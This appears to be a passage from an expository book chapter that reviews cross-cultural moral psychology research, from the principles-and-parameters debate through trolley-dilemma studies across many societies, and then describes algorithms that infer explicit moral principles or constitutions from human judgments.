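Universal moral grammar is supposed to apply to everyone, but most respondents to the web study lived in English-speaking countries. Their agreement about Switch could come from a shared upbringing as easily as from a shared human nature. Anyone who thinks that all children start with the same moral equipment also has to explain why societies differ so much over right and wrong. Linguists faced a similar question about languages, and moral psychologists borrowed one of their answers.

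### Principles and parameters

Around 1980, Chomsky and his colleagues proposed that all languages share a set of principles, some of which leave open a parameter, a choice between a few settings. The usual example is word order. English speakers put a verb before its object ("eat rice") and a preposition before its noun ("from Tokyo"). Japanese speakers do the reverse ("rice eat" and "Tokyo from"). On this view, both differences come from one parameter, which determines whether the main word of a phrase comes first or last. A child who works out the setting from a few short sentences then knows the order for phrases they have never heard. Thirty parameters with two settings each would allow about a billion grammars (2³⁰), but a child would need only thirty pieces of information to pick the right one. Many languages mix the two orders, and linguists still disagree about whether such parameters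 exist.

According to Hauser and colleagues, some elements of language are the same everywhere, some vary within a limited set of options, and some, such as the sounds that stand for particular things, vary freely. They say the principles and parameters make learning easier only because they rule out many languages that nobody could acquire. They use this account of language to explain morality, but say their analogy would hold without it, provided that something innate limits how far cultures can differ.

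In his 2006 book, quoted by Bucciarelli and colleagues, Hauser made the bolder claim that every newborn could build "a finite but large number of moral systems", and that the local culture sets the parameters. His example was Pakistan, where he said children's parameters are set to make it permissible, and even obligatory, for a family to kill a woman who cheats on her husband. He thought that culture has little further effect once the parameters are set, so acquiring a second morality is as hard as acquiring a second language. Hauser (2008) repeated the idea in his Tanner Lectures, where he described cultures as selecting from options that biology provides, including which killings to punish and which to permit.

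The Pakistani example is a poor one. Pakistani law punishes these killings and many Pakistanis condemn them, so the example describes at most a custom that some families follow. Speakers of one language don't disagree in this way about whether the verb comes first.

Prinz objects more generally that who may be harmed varies without limit and so doesn't look like a switch. Societies have allowed people to kill enemies, slaves, heretics, adulterers, trespassers and unwanted infants, in all sorts of combinations and conditions. Permission can also vary by degrees. Anthropologists working on the Fijian island of Yasawa reported that villagers find a wrong more acceptable the more distant the victim is from them, and that stealing from a luxury resort troubles them less than stealing from a neighbour. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (2015) reports that adults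 in five small-scale and two large-scale societies tended to condemn a wrong less if it happened far away or long ago, or if local authorities approved of it.

A defender can answer that the list of protected people is more like vocabulary than word order. Perhaps every moral grammar contains a rule against harming members of some group, and each culture is free to decide who belongs to that group. This would fit the evidence, but it would leave unexplained most of what parameters were supposed to explain. A child would have to learn from scratch who may be killed, which is one of the most important parts of a morality.

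Moral parameters are worth taking seriously only if evidence could count against them. If they exist, societies should fall into a few distinct types rather than along a continuum. People within a society should mostly agree, as speakers of a language do. Each parameter's setting should affect several kinds of case, as the Japanese setting affects both verbs and prepositions. Adults who move to another country should find its morality about as hard to pick up as its language. The web study already counts against the prediction of agreement, since its mostly American respondents were closely divided over the trolley case Loop-means. In *Moral Nativism: Some Controversies* (2016), Roger Rex and Paulo Abrantes concluded that there is little evidence of principles and parameters in moral judgment, although they thought people learn moral rules so easily that the brain must be prepared for them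 in some way.

### Trolley cases around the world

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest set of trolley judgments. Between June 2017 and March 2019, 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine website judged Switch, Footbridge and a version of Loop-means, in random order. Visitors saw pictures of the two possible outcomes and answered "What should the man in blue do?" At least 200 people in each of the 42 countries judged all three cases.

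In every country, support for sacrificing the one person was highest in Switch, lower in Loop-means, and lowest in Footbridge, with averages across countries of 81%, 72% and 51%. The gap between Switch and Loop-means seems to be much the same everywhere, because it differed between countries mainly where samples were small, as chance differences would. The gap between Loop-means and Footbridge varied more among the countries with large samples, so how much worse people find the push probably does differ between cultures.

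Two countries can rank the cases in the same order and still reach different verdicts. Suppose one country has average approval rates, and people in a second country distinguish the cases in the same way but are more reluctant to sacrifice anyone, which lowers the log odds of approval by 1 in every case. Approval in the second country would be 61% instead of 81% in Switch, 49% instead of 72% in Loop-means, and 28% instead of 51% in Footbridge. The order is the same, but the majority in the second country rejects the sacrifice in two of the three cases. A theory that explains only the order can't predict what most people in either country will say is right.

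Awad and colleagues argue that a universal order should be explained by basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, point out that no further evidence supports this inference. Every society has reason to discourage people from pushing one another to their deaths, so cultures could have arrived at the same order independently.

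The approval rates are harder to compare than the order. Only 11% of respondents in the earlier web study permitted the push in Footbridge, compared with an average of 51% in the Moral Machine. This may be partly because the Moral Machine asked what the man should do, whereas the web study asked whether the act was permissible. The Moral Machine's visitors were also unusual. Among the roughly 20,000 who described themselves in an optional survey, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. Since results from the two websites differ by 40 points, a 10-point difference between countries is weak evidence of a cultural difference.

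Language may account for some of the differences too. Awad and colleagues had the scenarios translated into ten languages, but not into Vietnamese, Turkish, Polish, Dutch or Swedish, so most visitors from several countries presumably read them in a foreign language. Costa and colleagues had found that this makes people more willing to push the man. Vietnam had the highest approval of the push of all 42 countries, which may reflect Vietnamese morality or may largely be an effect of reading in English.

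### Caution about what others will think

Awad and colleagues found that approval rates for the sacrifice correlated with relational mobility, the ease with which people in a society can leave old relationships and form new ones. Across 23 countries, the correlation was 0.67 in Switch, 0.56 in Loop-means and 0.64 in Footbridge, and it remained after they controlled for individualism, national income and religiosity. Asia accounted for most of the association, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.95, although the reported statistics imply that only about six Asian countries were included.

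Their explanation is that people who endorse the sacrifice seem less trustworthy, which hurts them more where friends are hard to replace. This pressure might make people keep an unpopular view to themselves, in which case the countries differ in moral performance but may share the same competence. Or it might make the sacrifice unthinkable, so that people hold different principles. Awad and colleagues allow for both possibilities, and we can't distinguish them by counting approvals.

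Jiang and Harvey asked English and Chinese participants how likely they would be to act, and how many people in 100 would find the act morally acceptable. Both groups rated their own likelihood of acting lower than the share of people they thought would accept it. This gap was larger among the Chinese participants, who were also less willing to throw the switch. Jiang and Harvey infer that the Chinese participants gave more weight to other people's opinions. If they are right, some of the apparent difference in principles is a difference in how much people want to stay within what others accept. In both groups, whether the people on the track would die or suffer injuries with no lasting effects made no difference, which fits Mikhail's rules better than a theory in which judgments depend on how horrifying the outcome is.

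### Personal force in 45 countries

For *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022), Bago and colleagues had 140 laboratories present Greene's cases to people in 45 countries. Participants had to read the cases in their native language, which removes the foreign-language problem. Nearly two-thirds of the 27,502 who finished were women, unlike the visitors to the Moral Machine.

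Bago and colleagues grouped the countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. In all three, participants found an act less acceptable if it required personal force, and also if it required harm as a means. The evidence for a combined effect of the two was less clear. The researchers measured it with Bayes factors, which are how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't, and they counted anything above 10 as strong evidence. The factor for the combined effect was about 150 billion in the Western cluster, 9.4 in the Southern one and 0.6 in the Eastern one.

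These figures have more ordinary explanations than a moral parameter that Western and Eastern countries set differently. Bago and colleagues had planned to exclude people who failed attention checks, found the material confusing or already knew the trolley problem, which removed 80.6% of the sample. This left 690 people in the Southern cluster for this test, when they had wanted 1,800. When they put back the people who knew the problem, the Bayes factor in the South rose to about 3 million. With no exclusions at all, the evidence for the combined effect was strong in the East as well for the trolley stories. It remained inconclusive in both clusters for the speedboat stories, but these were written for Americans, and more people in the East and South had said the dilemmas confused them. A learner that treated every missing effect as a cultural difference would therefore have wrongly inferred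 one from these results.

Bago and colleagues also predicted that people in collectivist countries would be more sensitive to force and intention. Their planned tests neither supported this nor ruled it out.

### Small communities

All these participants could read and had access to the internet. Laura Abarbanell and Hauser (2010) therefore took trolley-style dilemmas to rural Maya in Mexico, in the local language. In one pair of stories, a truck is speeding towards five people. A bystander can save them in the first story by keeping quiet while another man walks into the truck's path, and in the second by calling the man into the road. People in large societies usually judge calling him more harshly than keeping quiet. The rural Maya did not, though they did judge harm as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect. A more educated and less rural Maya group judged actions to be worse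 than omissions. In a summary by The Psychologist, Abarbanell and Hauser suggest that close social ties may explain the result, since people who owe each other a great deal have less excuse for standing by. They also suggest that some moral distinctions may be universal while others depend on a society's way of life.

This finding is the best candidate for a moral parameter in the trolley literature, because a distinction seems to be present in some societies and absent in another. It also fits Cushman and colleagues' finding that people can state the action principle much more easily than the intention principle. If people learn the action principle from explicit teaching, it should vary more between cultures than a principle nobody mentions. But the two Maya groups lived in the same region and differed mainly in schooling and contact with towns, so if there is a parameter, a culture doesn't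 set it the same way for all its children.

Winking and Koster (2021), in *Small-scale utilitarianism*, repeated the test in a Nicaraguan village of about 350 Mayangna and Miskito farmers. Because trolleys are unknown there, they added a version with cattle. A stampede is heading for five men, and someone can either shut a gate to send it towards one man or push a man off a fence into the gap to stop it. In the first study, 95 people said whether they would act. In the second, 120 people rated the act from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good").

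| Case | Would act | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Trolley, switch | 93.5% | 3.70 |
| Trolley, push | 78.1% | 3.64 |
| Stampede, gate | 93.9% | 3.68 |
| Stampede, push | 62.1% | 3.44 |

The villagers approved of sacrificing one person to save five at higher rates than people in nearly every country in the Moral Machine data. Like the rural Maya, they showed no sign of judging actions more harshly than omissions. Approval was lower for the push than for the switch or gate in every comparison, but only the 32-point difference in the first stampede study was statistically significant. In the second study, approval was almost equal in the two trolley cases.

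Mikhail's rules forbid both pushes, yet villagers on average rated them between neutral and good. Villagers often explained their judgments without being asked, and in nearly three-quarters of their comments they counted lives. One said of the man at the fence, "He did well, because only one will die instead of five". If villagers have a rule against battery as a means, it rarely determines their judgment in these cases.

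The measurements are open to doubt, however. Some villagers took part in two rounds of the first study, and the share of them who refused to act rose from 8.5% to 27.7% between rounds. Winking and Koster themselves say this casts doubt on the measure. In the second study, the stories were long and strange and led to many questions, which an assistant answered with phrases such as "one would die" to avoid suggesting a verdict. The precaution was sensible, but avoiding the word "killed" may have made people less likely to notice what the push involves.

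PsyPost's *Yali horticulturalists in Papua are less willing to sacrifice one person* (2021) describes a comparison of 109 Yali, who farm in the highlands of Papua, with 95 Canadians. The Yali were less willing to sacrifice one person to save five, and Winking and Koster report that the Yali rate was lower than any previously recorded. The researchers who questioned the Yali thought that many feared revenge from the dead man's family, which is a real danger in Yali life. If so, they refused because they expected the sacrifice to cause more deaths than the story mentioned. The whole difference in judgment may then come from different beliefs about the circumstances rather than from a stricter rule against killing.

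### The weight of intentions

Trolley cases concern harms that someone knowingly causes. A more basic question is whether people everywhere judge deliberate wrongs more harshly than accidental ones. That principle should be part of a universal moral grammar if any principle is.

In 2016 the anthropologist Clark Barrett and colleagues tested how much intention affects moral judgment, using 322 people in ten societies, eight small-scale and two Western. Participants heard about thefts, injuries, poisonings and breaches of food taboos, some deliberate and some accidental, and rated how bad each act was on a five-point scale. The weight they gave to intention varied a great deal between societies, and on Yasawa, in Fiji, it seemed to make no difference whether an act was intended.

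In Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber doubted that words such as "bad person" and "on purpose" have close enough equivalents in ten societies for the ratings to be compared numerically. He noted that the Yasawans chose roughly the middle of the scale for everything, and suspected that they thought this was the proper way to answer. The theft story was also about strangers, whereas nearly everybody on Yasawa knows each other. Barrett replied in the comments that differences in interpretation might explain "some, much, or all of the variance". Another commenter, Thom Scott-Phillips, pointed out that this concession undermines the paper's conclusion, since the data show only that people answered the questions differently.

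Other evidence suggests that people can understand that intentions matter morally without always considering them when they judge. Yasawans have norms against speculating about what others are thinking. They tended to condemn accidents more than failed attempts, but did the reverse when experimenters prompted them to think about thoughts before judging. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe something similar in Madagascar, where people expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple didn't know they were related, and the whole community has to repair the damage. The Malagasy consider intention when judging other wrongs. Astuti and Bloch argue that they do so even for incest, but also face a separate and more troubling question about what such acts would do to society. A researcher who asked only about incest might therefore wrongly conclude that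 the Malagasy ignore intention.

*Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (2021) adds that people everywhere judge some matters by actions and outcomes alone. In Western law, for example, strict liability can make a company liable for a defective product however careful it was. Societies may therefore agree that intentions matter but differ over which cases this applies to. That would be variation within limits, as Hauser predicted, but the limits would be wide, and a learner would have to find out separately whether intentions matter for theft, poisoning, incest and faulty goods.

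### The Moral Machine's country clusters

The Moral Machine website was built mainly to study self-driving cars. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, working with another team, analysed almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw a car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should kill. The groups differed in features such as number, age, sex, fitness, social status, and whether they were crossing legally. The team varied these features at random to estimate how much each changed the chance that visitors would spare a group. The strongest preferences overall were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

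The team then grouped 130 countries by the similarity of these estimates and found three clusters. The Western cluster covers North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists largely of Latin America, with France and some countries under French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern cluster, where people also had a weaker preference for humans over pets.

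The three clusters are weak evidence for a parameter with three settings, because the method would have produced clusters from almost any data, just as one can sort people into short, medium and tall. The clusters differ mostly in the strength of a preference, not its direction. The differences also come from country averages, which hide how much people in the same country disagree. The data fit preferences that vary by degree between societies somewhat better than they fit a parameter with discrete settings.

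### One model or many

An engineer who wants an AI system to learn values from people in several cultures must decide how much to combine their data. Pooling everything into one model is simplest, but it can produce a principle that nobody holds.

Suppose one group divides food in proportion to work and another in proportion to need, measured by how many people each person has to feed. Ana and Ben have ten fish to divide. Ana did 80% of the work but has only 20% of the mouths to feed, so the first group gives her eight fish and the second gives her two. A model trained to minimise squared error on equal numbers of answers from both groups will give her five, which both groups consider unfair. Over many such cases, it will learn the formula "half by work, half by need".

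If 90% of the data came from the first group, Ana would get 7.4 fish, which is close to that group's rule and far from the other's. Tests might miss this problem if they use cases where the two rules agree. For example, when Ana has done 80% of the work and has 80% of the mouths to feed, both groups and the pooled model give her eight fish. With yes-or-no verdicts, opposite rules can cancel out. If one group permits exactly the acts that an equally large group forbids, the pooled approval rate is 50% for every act, and the model will give no weight to any of the acts' features.

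Fitting a separate model to each culture avoids this, but it needs a lot of data from each one. Researchers also have to decide where one culture ends and another begins, and the two Maya groups show that they can't do this from geography alone.

A hierarchical model estimates each group's rule from the group's own data, then moves the estimate towards the average of all the groups, moving it further when the group has less data. Suppose approval of the push in Footbridge averages 51% across countries, and the true national rates typically differ from this by about 10 percentage points. In a new community, 5 of 25 people approve, or 20%. With 25 people, the sampling error is also about 10 points, so the model gives equal weight to the local figure and the average, and estimates 35.5%. If 80 of 400 people had approved, the sampling error would be only 2.5 points, so the local figure would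 get 94% of the weight and the estimate would be about 22%.

A learner can share some quantities across countries more than others. Judging by the data of Awad and colleagues, it could use nearly the same gap between Switch and Loop-means for every country, let the extra objection to pushing vary somewhat, and let overall willingness to sacrifice vary freely. Researchers have also fitted hierarchical models to the Moral Machine's car dilemmas.

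But an ordinary hierarchical model assumes that groups cluster around a single average. If half the world's communities divided fish by work and the other half by need, the model would pull its estimate for every small community towards "half by work, half by need", a rule that no community holds. A better model would assume two types of community and use the first few answers to decide which type a new one belongs to. The dispute between Hauser and Prinz therefore affects how a learner should be designed. If moralities differ only in the settings of a few switches, a learner with those switches built in can identify a new community's rules from a handful of well-chosen cases. If who may be harmed varies without limit, no list of types will be complete, and a learner that relies on one will misclassify some communities with high confidence. The cross-cultural data so far suggest that most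 of what researchers have measured varies by degree, with the distinction between actions and omissions as a possible exception.

None of these models will help if the learner records only verdicts. Given the Yali answers, all three could correctly predict that most Yali would refuse to sacrifice one man for five. They would also predict a refusal when the one man has no family to avenge him, which would be wrong if the Yali had refused because they feared revenge. To learn the principle, the system would have to ask people what they expected to happen next.

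## Algorithms that extract explicit moral principles

Some programs do part of the linguist's work by inferring a rule, a set of weights or a written principle from people's verdicts or choices. A person can read the result, object to it, or apply it by hand to a new case. The programs differ mainly in how much their designers specify before giving them any data.

### Rules from ethicists' verdicts

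The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built an early example, MedEthEx, in the mid-2000s. It dealt with one kind of dilemma, in which a patient has refused a treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The Andersons scored each option from −2 to +2 on three duties: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good. Ethicists judged which option was right. For example, they judged that the worker should accept the decision of a patient who refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs.

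MedEthEx used inductive logic programming, a search for logical rules that cover every positive example and no negative ones. The search starts with a rule so general that any action counts as preferable to any other. The program then adds conditions, each setting a minimum for how well one action must do on a duty compared with the other. Once the rule covers no negative examples, the program keeps it and starts another for any positive examples not yet covered. In English, the resulting principle was that the worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause harm or give up a great deal of benefit. As far as the Andersons knew, no ethicist had stated this principle before, so the program may have found a rule that ethicists were using without having stated it.

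The scores allowed 18 versions of the dilemma. The program learned from four, and ethicists agreed with its answers to the other 14. But four verdicts leave 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible sets of answers to the remaining cases, so those verdicts alone can't have determined the rule. The form of the rule's conditions excluded many of these sets. Each condition is a minimum, so doing better on a duty can never count against an action. A person also had to decide how autonomous a refusal was, which is often the hardest question on a real ward.

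GenEth, a later program by the Andersons, did not need a complete list of duties at the start. If two cases had the same description but opposite verdicts, the program flagged the contradiction, and an ethicist could add a feature that distinguished them. This is a sensible way to find missing features, but it works only if someone happens to enter both cases.

### Weights on kin, group and strangers

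A rule learned this way either applies or doesn't. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) instead describes a model that learns weights for how much each person cares about others, depending on how they are related. The model infers these weights from people's choices about who benefits.

The model gives person i a utility, which is a number for how good an outcome is in that person's eyes:

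Uᵢ = (1 − γ)Rᵢ + γ Σⱼ αᵢⱼRⱼ

Here Rᵢ is the person's own welfare, Rⱼ is the welfare of another person j, and γ is how much the person cares about others overall. The weight αᵢⱼ on each other person is mostly a sum of weights on relationships, such as being kin, belonging to the same group, having done each other favours, or simply being a person. Someone's sister therefore gets the weight for kin plus the weight for people in general. The model can also add a personal attachment that no relationship explains. People choose by the noisy rationality rule, so they are more likely, but not certain, to choose better options.

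The learner works backwards from choices to weights with Bayes' rule. It is "hierarchical" because it estimates each person's weights w and the typical weights of that person's group together:

P(w, group | choices) ∝ P(choices | w) × P(w | group) × P(group)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right measures how well the weights predict what the person did. The second measures how common such weights are in the group, and the third represents what the learner believed about the group beforehand.

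Suppose Rosa can give 3 units of help to her sister or 5 units to a stranger, without giving up anything herself. For simplicity, the learner considers only two hypotheses. If Rosa is partial, she puts a weight of 0.6 on kin and 0.2 on people in general. If she is impartial, the weights are 0.1 and 0.7. Assume that γβ = 1, where β is the reliability of her choices.

| | Rosa is partial | Rosa is impartial |
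|---|---|---|
| Weight on her sister | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Weight on the stranger | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Value of helping her sister | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 |
| Value of helping the stranger | 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 | 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 |
| Probability that she helps her sister | 80% | 25% |

Rosa helps her sister. If the learner initially considered the hypotheses equally likely, the probability that Rosa is partial rises from 50% to 0.80/(0.80 + 0.25), or 76%. If it had already learned that only a quarter of her community is partial, the probability rises from 25% to 52%, and a second choice of the same kind raises it to 77%. The learner can then predict how Rosa will treat a cousin it has never seen her with. In the full model, the weights vary continuously, and Rosa's choice also slightly changes the estimate for her group.

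Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model by simulating 20 agents in two groups. A learner saw between 500 and 2,000 decisions, mostly by its own relatives and group. It soon recovered the weights of those agents but stayed unsure about the other group. It was also slow to work out which agents exchanged favours, since such pairs were rare. The simulated agents made decisions in the way the learner assumed, so the test shows that the inference works under that assumption but provides no evidence that people decide this way.

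The designers fixed the list of six relationships in advance: self, kin, group, all people, and direct and indirect reciprocity. The list leaves out how a harm comes about. In Switch and Footbridge, everyone is a stranger and the same numbers live and die, so the model gives both acts the same value and can't permit one and forbid the other, whatever the weights. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest combining their model with work on how people learn rules such as "do not intend harm". Without those rules, a learner would have to treat most people's answers to Footbridge as noise.

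Unlike most work on value learning, they also ask which weights the learner should adopt for itself. In their account, a child copies the weights of people the child values, and adjusts them when they clash with an attachment. A man who looks down on a group and then comes to love one of its members may start to give the whole group more weight. In the simulations, if a quarter of each generation formed an attachment to a randomly chosen agent, impartial principles prevailed within about three generations. If agents mostly became attached to those they already dealt with, the change took about ten generations.

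### Individual and group weights from real choices

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applies the hierarchical method to real data from the Moral Machine, which presents dilemmas about self-driving cars. The dilemmas involve twenty kinds of character, plus factors such as whether someone is crossing on a red light. Kim and colleagues wrote out a table of ones and zeros that breaks these down into 18 features. An elderly woman, for example, counts as "female" and "old". In the model, each respondent has a weight for every feature, and each choice gets a total by adding up the weights for the features of the characters it would save. The bigger the difference between the two totals, the more likely the respondent is to make the choice with the higher total.

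The model also learns which weights are correlated. People who value infants highly will probably value pregnant women highly too, so evidence about one weight can help estimate the other.

To test the model, Kim and colleagues used respondents who had each judged 13 dilemmas. The model learned from the first eight judgments and predicted the last five, for samples of 4 to 128 people. Its predictions improved as the sample grew. It did better than a version that ignored differences between individuals, and better than one that treated each person in isolation, which gained nothing from additional respondents. In a separate American sample, people took longer over the dilemmas where the model put the chance of either choice near one half. This supports the model, because its weights were fitted without using response times.

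The individual weights need more caution. Eight yes-or-no answers can't determine 18 weights, so much of the model's estimate for one respondent comes from the rest of the sample. This helps with prediction, but if an AI system told someone "you value doctors this much", it might largely be describing other people in the sample.

The table of features matters just as much. The model can find that people value doctors or the young because somebody named those columns. Since it only adds weights, it can't find that people excuse a child, but not an adult, for crossing on red unless somebody adds a column for that combination.

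### Finding the principles that a simple model lacks

Adding every combination of features to a model is impractical, because even a basic description of the Moral Machine's dilemmas gives more than 11,000 combinations of three features. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) uses a neural network to identify which combinations are worth adding.

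The usual way to improve a simple model is to look at its biggest errors. In a very large dataset, many of the biggest errors are flukes. If y is the observed answer, f the true pattern, g the simple model and σ² the variance of the noise, the expected squared error is

E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ²

Only the first term on the right is error due to the model. With enough data, a neural network's predictions can come closer to f than the raw answers do. Agrawal and colleagues therefore look for the dilemmas where the simple model and the network disagree most. They call the method scientific regret minimisation because it penalises a model only for avoidable errors.

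In one dilemma, a car must hit either four people or a dog and three cats, and 99.4% of 649 respondents apparently chose to kill the people. The simple model had predicted 11.5%, which made this its biggest error. The network also predicted a low share, 16.8%, and in each of 44 closely similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% of respondents chose to kill the people. The odd result was almost certainly a fault in the data, so inventing a principle to explain it would have been wasted effort.

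The biggest disagreements with the network were more useful. The simple model gave every character a value, with penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. In one dilemma, the two penalties together outweighed the difference in value between a person and an animal, so the model predicted that 70% of respondents would choose to kill the person, but only 30% did. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that people apply a further principle, that humans come before animals whoever is breaking the law. They added this principle, refitted the model, and repeated the process. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted choices it had not been fitted to, out of about 15 million choices between groups of pedestrians.

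| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
| Value of each character only | 71.9% |
| Values and penalties together | 75.6% |
| With six contrasts added, such as human against animal | 76.0% |
| After three more rounds of additions | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

The readable model ended up as accurate as the network. Neither could do much better, because people disagree about the dilemmas. Even predicting the majority's answer to every dilemma would be right only 80.4% of the time, and that figure is an overestimate because the same answers are used both to determine the majority and to score the predictions.

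Overall accuracy rose by only 1.2 percentage points after the first combined model, but the method revealed effects that nobody had planned to study. Agrawal and colleagues tested three of them in new experiments, registering their predictions beforehand. In one, people chose between saving a person and saving a dog, and they saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than other men in all 18 comparisons. In another, people were more lenient towards children who crossed illegally alone than towards children who did so with an adult, although one of the four expected differences did not appear. These experiments are the best evidence in this line of work that an algorithm has identified a real feature of moral judgment.

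The neural network removes less of the designers' influence than it seems to. The first round used six contrasts, such as young against old and male against female, that the Moral Machine's creators had built into the dilemmas. The network's 42 inputs record who is on each side, which way the car is heading and who has the green light. They don't record whether harm is used as a means, so the method could not find the principle of double effect with any amount of data. A person also has to name each pattern. Agrawal and colleagues describe the result about criminals as dehumanisation, and argue that the value the model gives to criminals already includes ordinary ideas of desert. But a respondent who thinks that criminals forfeit some protection would make the same choices.

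In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) base more of the grouping on data. They collected 101 people's judgments of 300 scenarios about killing, deceiving and breaking the law. Their program, COMETH, groups scenarios that drew similar judgments and uses a language model to help describe them in general terms. It scored about 60% for agreement with the majority, roughly double the score of a language model asked for verdicts directly. The researchers still chose the three rules and the six kinds of action.

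### Principles written by language models

Language models can propose principles in ordinary words, which removes the need for a table of features. In Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model judges answers by a written list of principles called a constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this process, starting with the judgments to search for the constitution.

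The data are pairs of AI answers to the same request, with a record of which answer somebody preferred. If c is a constitution of at most n principles, the aim is to find

arg max over c of agreement(p₀, p_M(c)), with |c| ≤ n

where p₀ is the original set of preferences and p_M(c) is the set that a language model M produces when it follows c. The algorithm has five steps:

1. A language model sees one pair at a time and suggests principles that would explain the preference.
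2. The program groups suggestions with similar wording.
3. It picks one at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each principle to every pair, and says which answer the principle favours or that it is irrelevant.
5. The program discards principles that are rarely relevant or often wrong, and keeps the n best.

Most of these preferences concern the tone, length and usefulness of answers, but some concern ethical questions. The procedure and its difficulties would be the same for moral verdicts.

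A constitution is hard to test because the model that applies it already has preferences. On a standard dataset, a model with a constitution predicted people's choices about as well as the same model without one. That result can't show whether the constitution captured anything, so Findeis and colleagues also reversed every preference in the data. With 324 pairs for learning and 324 for testing, the model agreed with the reversed preferences 34% of the time by itself and 61% of the time with a constitution. The written principles therefore carried enough information to move the model against its own preferences, though 61% is not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

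Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, tried to improve the first steps. Many of the suggested principles were far too specific, such as engaging with the user's interest in a particular hot sauce, so they asked for more general ones and took the most typical from each group. In a second version, the language model also saw several similar pairs at once. The table gives accuracy on new pairs, and the last column shows the results when the model followed irrelevant principles, such as preferring cats to dogs.

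| Data | Original method | Improved versions | Irrelevant principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial pairs made from five known principles | 92.0% | 93.0–94.0% | 62.5% |
| Pairs with a large gap in rated quality | 71.2% | 73.8–76.2% | 47.0% |
| Ordinary pairs about harmlessness | 60.7% | 60.6–60.8% | 56.6% |

When five principles had produced the data, the method could predict new pairs very well. On the ordinary pairs, a model using the extracted constitution scored only about four points higher than one using principles about cats. The choices may not have followed any short list of principles, or the answers may have differed too little for any method to explain the choices. Henneking and Beger note that even people struggle to guess which of these answers was preferred.

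### Whether different runs find the same principles

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) ran the method with six language models on three datasets. On one dataset, two models produced constitutions that predicted new choices almost equally well, at 65.7% and 66.0%. The first favoured answers that expressed understanding of the user's concern and paid attention to relationships. The second favoured answers that invited the user to say more, avoided repetition and gave practical advice about cash flow.

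Two constitutions can be equally accurate and still disagree. If each is wrong about roughly a third of the pairs, and their errors don't overlap, they could give opposite answers on as many as 68% of the pairs. Someone who read only one of them wouldn't know that the other fitted just as well.

The same wording can also lead to different verdicts. When two models both judged a principle relevant to a pair, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72% of the time. A single model that applied the same principle twice gave the same answer 81% of the time, so some of the disagreement is random and some comes from how each model interprets the wording. Stronger models than these six might be more consistent, but the wording would be just as vague.

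Another problem, which Schwind raised about Mikhail's rules, is how to combine principles that conflict. A constitution lists principles without specifying which one takes precedence. Clifford and colleagues compared two ways of using the same list. In one, a language model read the list and made the choice. In the other, each principle counted as one vote and the majority decided. The two methods gave the same answer for only 73% of pairs. The language model was more accurate, at 64.5% against 60.7%, presumably because it filled gaps in the list with its own preferences, in which case the list doesn't fully explain its choices.

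They also tried ICAI+, which tests suggested principles early, discards weak ones and has the language model rewrite middling ones using the cases where they failed. Many of the rewritten principles contain exceptions, such as "unless the prompt explicitly requests general concepts". Agreement between the two methods rose to 78%, and voting became nearly as accurate as the language model (64.6% against 65.5%). This is useful because anyone can check a vote by counting. But ICAI+ did little to make different models interpret a principle the same way.

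A fully explicit rule for combining principles can be hard to read, even when it is a decision tree, which checks one principle at a time and seems like the most transparent option. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) end points to reproduce a majority vote among an odd number d of principles. For 29 principles, that is at least 16,384 end points, although a person could carry out the same vote with a tally on paper.

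### Operative principles or plausible summaries

A principle can predict choices without having influenced them. Findeis and colleagues found that the principle "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched about 57% of choices in two large datasets. Hardly anyone sets out to reward padding, but people may prefer answers with more information, which tend to be longer, or they may take length as a sign of effort. Findeis and colleagues say that their method finds correlations and can't show which principles people used.

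*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how an algorithm could wrongly guess the reason for a preference. A user wrote, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One AI answer asked for the problem in English. The other was longer and asked what "flurk" and "glooben" meant. The person judging them preferred the second. An algorithm might infer that the person likes detail, but the person said the first answer sounded snarky and dismissive.

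Bell and colleagues therefore extract principles from people's stated reasons, and add others from a survey about how AI should behave in general. When 51 people compared the result with a constitution from the original method, 41 preferred the new one for their own use. This is evidence about which principles people endorse, but it doesn't show which ones produced the earlier choices. The preference may also be due entirely to the survey's principles about safety and fairness. When other participants rated the principles one at a time, they showed little preference between the two constitutions.

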